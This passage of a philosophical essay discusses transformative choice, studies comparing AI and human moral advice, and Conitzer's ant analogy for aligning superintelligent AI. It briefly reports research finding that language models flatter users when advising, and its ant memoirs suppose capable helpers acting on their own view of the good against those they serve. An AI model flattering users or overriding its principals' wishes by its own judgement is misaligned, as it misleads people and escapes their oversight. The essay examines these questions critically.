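Elizabeth Harman replied to Paul in 2015 that people can rely on what others tell them about choices like Joan's, so Joan might be able to take the vampires' word for it. You can have evidence that an experience would be good for you without knowing what it is like. If 100 people much like Joan became vampires and 95 of them said their lives were better for it, she would have a reason to become one too.

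Paul objects that you can't learn from other people's reports how you in particular will respond. She also thinks that someone who relies only on such reports is no longer choosing from their own point of view. A more capable mind could answer the first objection if it could predict Joan's response accurately, but it could not so easily answer the second. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience because they want to discover what it is like and who they will become. If Joan were curious, this would give her a reason to try the new life, but not a way to judge whether that life was better.

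Another problem with testimony is that the change itself may make people glad they changed. Harman pointed out in 2009 that a teenager who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad she had him, although it might have been better for her to wait. The vampires may likewise be glad they changed because vampires like being vampires. So even if the mind truthfully told Joan that she would never regret the change, she couldn't conclude that it would be good for her. She would have better evidence if some people had made the change, returned to their old lives and still recommended it.

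### How people rate moral advice from machines

People already ask AI for advice about their lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

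In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) included raters who knew more about ethics. They chose 20 dilemmas the column had published after the release of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, and showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would copy his style. Their 187 participants were members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. Participants who compared the two replies without knowing who had written them preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The panel preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of its members made this comparison, so the result could easily be due to chance.

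They then asked 642 other people whether they preferred advice from a human or a machine.

| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Most people preferred a human adviser at first, but many seem to have changed their minds once they could read the advice. So people may come to trust a machine's moral advice quite quickly, which would be fortunate if the advice were good but dangerous if it were bad.

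We can't tell from these ratings which it is. The researchers had no list of correct answers, so they measured how good the advice seemed to people using their own moral judgement. If those people are poor judges, they will give high ratings to bad advice. Suppose someone had asked 900 Roman citizens to rate advice on what to do with a runaway slave. An adviser who recommended a mild punishment would probably have scored higher than one who said that nobody should own slaves. A mind that had discovered a good that people don't yet recognise might score badly for the same reason.

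People may also respond to features of advice other than its content. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without being told which was which. The Psychologist reports that they tended to find GPT-4's more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching Appiah's style, but readers may still be impressed by qualities that wrong advice can also have. In *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people compared ChatGPT's answers with columnists' answers and found ChatGPT's more balanced, complete and empathetic.

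Flattery could raise ratings as well. *Tailored to you* cites research in which language models were more inclined than people to tell users what they wanted to hear when giving advice. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. That is somewhat reassuring, but a clever adviser could produce a convincing justification for a wrong answer.

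A model that writes well about ethics may also fail to follow its own principles. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) notes that current research suggests a gap between how well models discuss moral concepts and how consistently they apply them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in *Scientific American*, says we should treat investigations of AI's ethical ability with some skepticism, given how hard the column's questions are. Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o may well give wiser advice, but higher ratings in the same experiments would not be enough to show it.

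### Humans who serve ants

Even if people could recognise that a mind was wise and meant well, they would still have to tell it what they wanted. Vincent Conitzer asks whether they could in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* The paper is about alignment, which here means directing an AI to do what people want by their own standards. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story through short memoirs by the human helpers.

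In one memoir, the humans who help the ants get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals next to ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants would have been better off without helpers, but they could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain an anteater farm to them afterwards.

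The ants might try to prevent this by allowing only actions they can recognise. In another memoir, the humans obey such a rule when a deadly fungus breaks out. They understand the disease and lead infected ants away from the colony, an action ants can recognise. But the rule forbids them to develop an antifungal drug, because that is too far beyond anything ants understand, and many colonies collapse.

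A third group of humans may do anything that leaves the ant hill and the rest of the ants' way of life unchanged. They prevent new diseases, fill Mars with laboratories, and plan to move the Earth when the sun becomes dangerous. The ants are safe, but they can never live anywhere else, even if they would like to and would need only slightly different ant hills. Joan might be quite happy with a helper like this. It would protect her daughter and friends and leave the rest of her life alone, but it would never offer her the life worth 6,000.

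The last group tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed, and engineers build the spaceships. The Council's approach resembles Yudkowsky's plan to act on what people would want if they knew more, but Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would have to be very different from an ant. The Council could give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants rather than the ants' view.

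If the ants' helpers stay within the ants' concepts, they let the ants die of a disease they know how to treat, but if they go beyond those concepts, they have to decide for themselves what the ants would want. This is less of a problem when the ants can recognise the result. They don't understand drugs, but they would presumably prefer a living colony to a dead one. Patients accept treatments they don't understand for the same reason. Joan could let a more capable mind cure her daughter by a method no human could follow, since she would know whether her daughter had got better, but she has no such test for a good she can't conceive of.

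### Where Conitzer thinks the comparison may fail

Conitzer allows that a future AI might be only a little more intelligent than we are, rather than as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. A talented person might then almost be able to follow its thinking on one subject after a lifetime of study, so people could still usefully take part in decisions. Conitzer doubts the gap would be this small, because humans appeared so recently that it would be surprising if minds could not go much further, and because quantum physics already seems close to the limit of what we can grasp. His doubt depends on whether a more capable mind's concepts can be taught to humans, which remains unsettled.

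An AI might also surpass us only in some ways. It could be far better at engineering but understand much of the world less well than we do, or it could imitate people very effectively without understanding much. Such machines could be extremely dangerous, but we might still have the concepts to understand their plans. Conitzer thinks existing alignment work may be better suited to machines of this kind.

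An AI might surpass humans intellectually but have no access to what it is like to be one, and this is the possibility that matters most for Joan. It might know everything about her brain but not what it is like for her to hear a friend's voice. She would then have evidence about her life that the AI lacked, so it would have reason to ask her. Joan can describe her life, unlike the ants, whose council learns very little from them. But she couldn't tell the AI what an unfamiliar kind of life would be like for her, because she wouldn't know either.

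Conitzer thinks a great deal depends on whether moral realism, which is value realism about right and wrong, is true. If there are facts about what is right, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them, and it could use them to fill the gaps in people's instructions. People might then feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it, provided it was also inclined to do what is right. If there are no such facts, it couldn't use them to correct itself when the instructions led to results people never intended, as happened with the anteater farms.

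In a footnote, Conitzer adds that realism is reassuring only to people who care more about what is right than about their own interests. Suppose it is right to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard. He asks whether we would be willing to let that happen, and whether we can be sure it isn't right. Someone who would refuse, however wise she believed the machine to be, holds at least one judgement that its advice could not change. If she wanted the machine to respect that judgement, she would have to say so before giving it the power to act.
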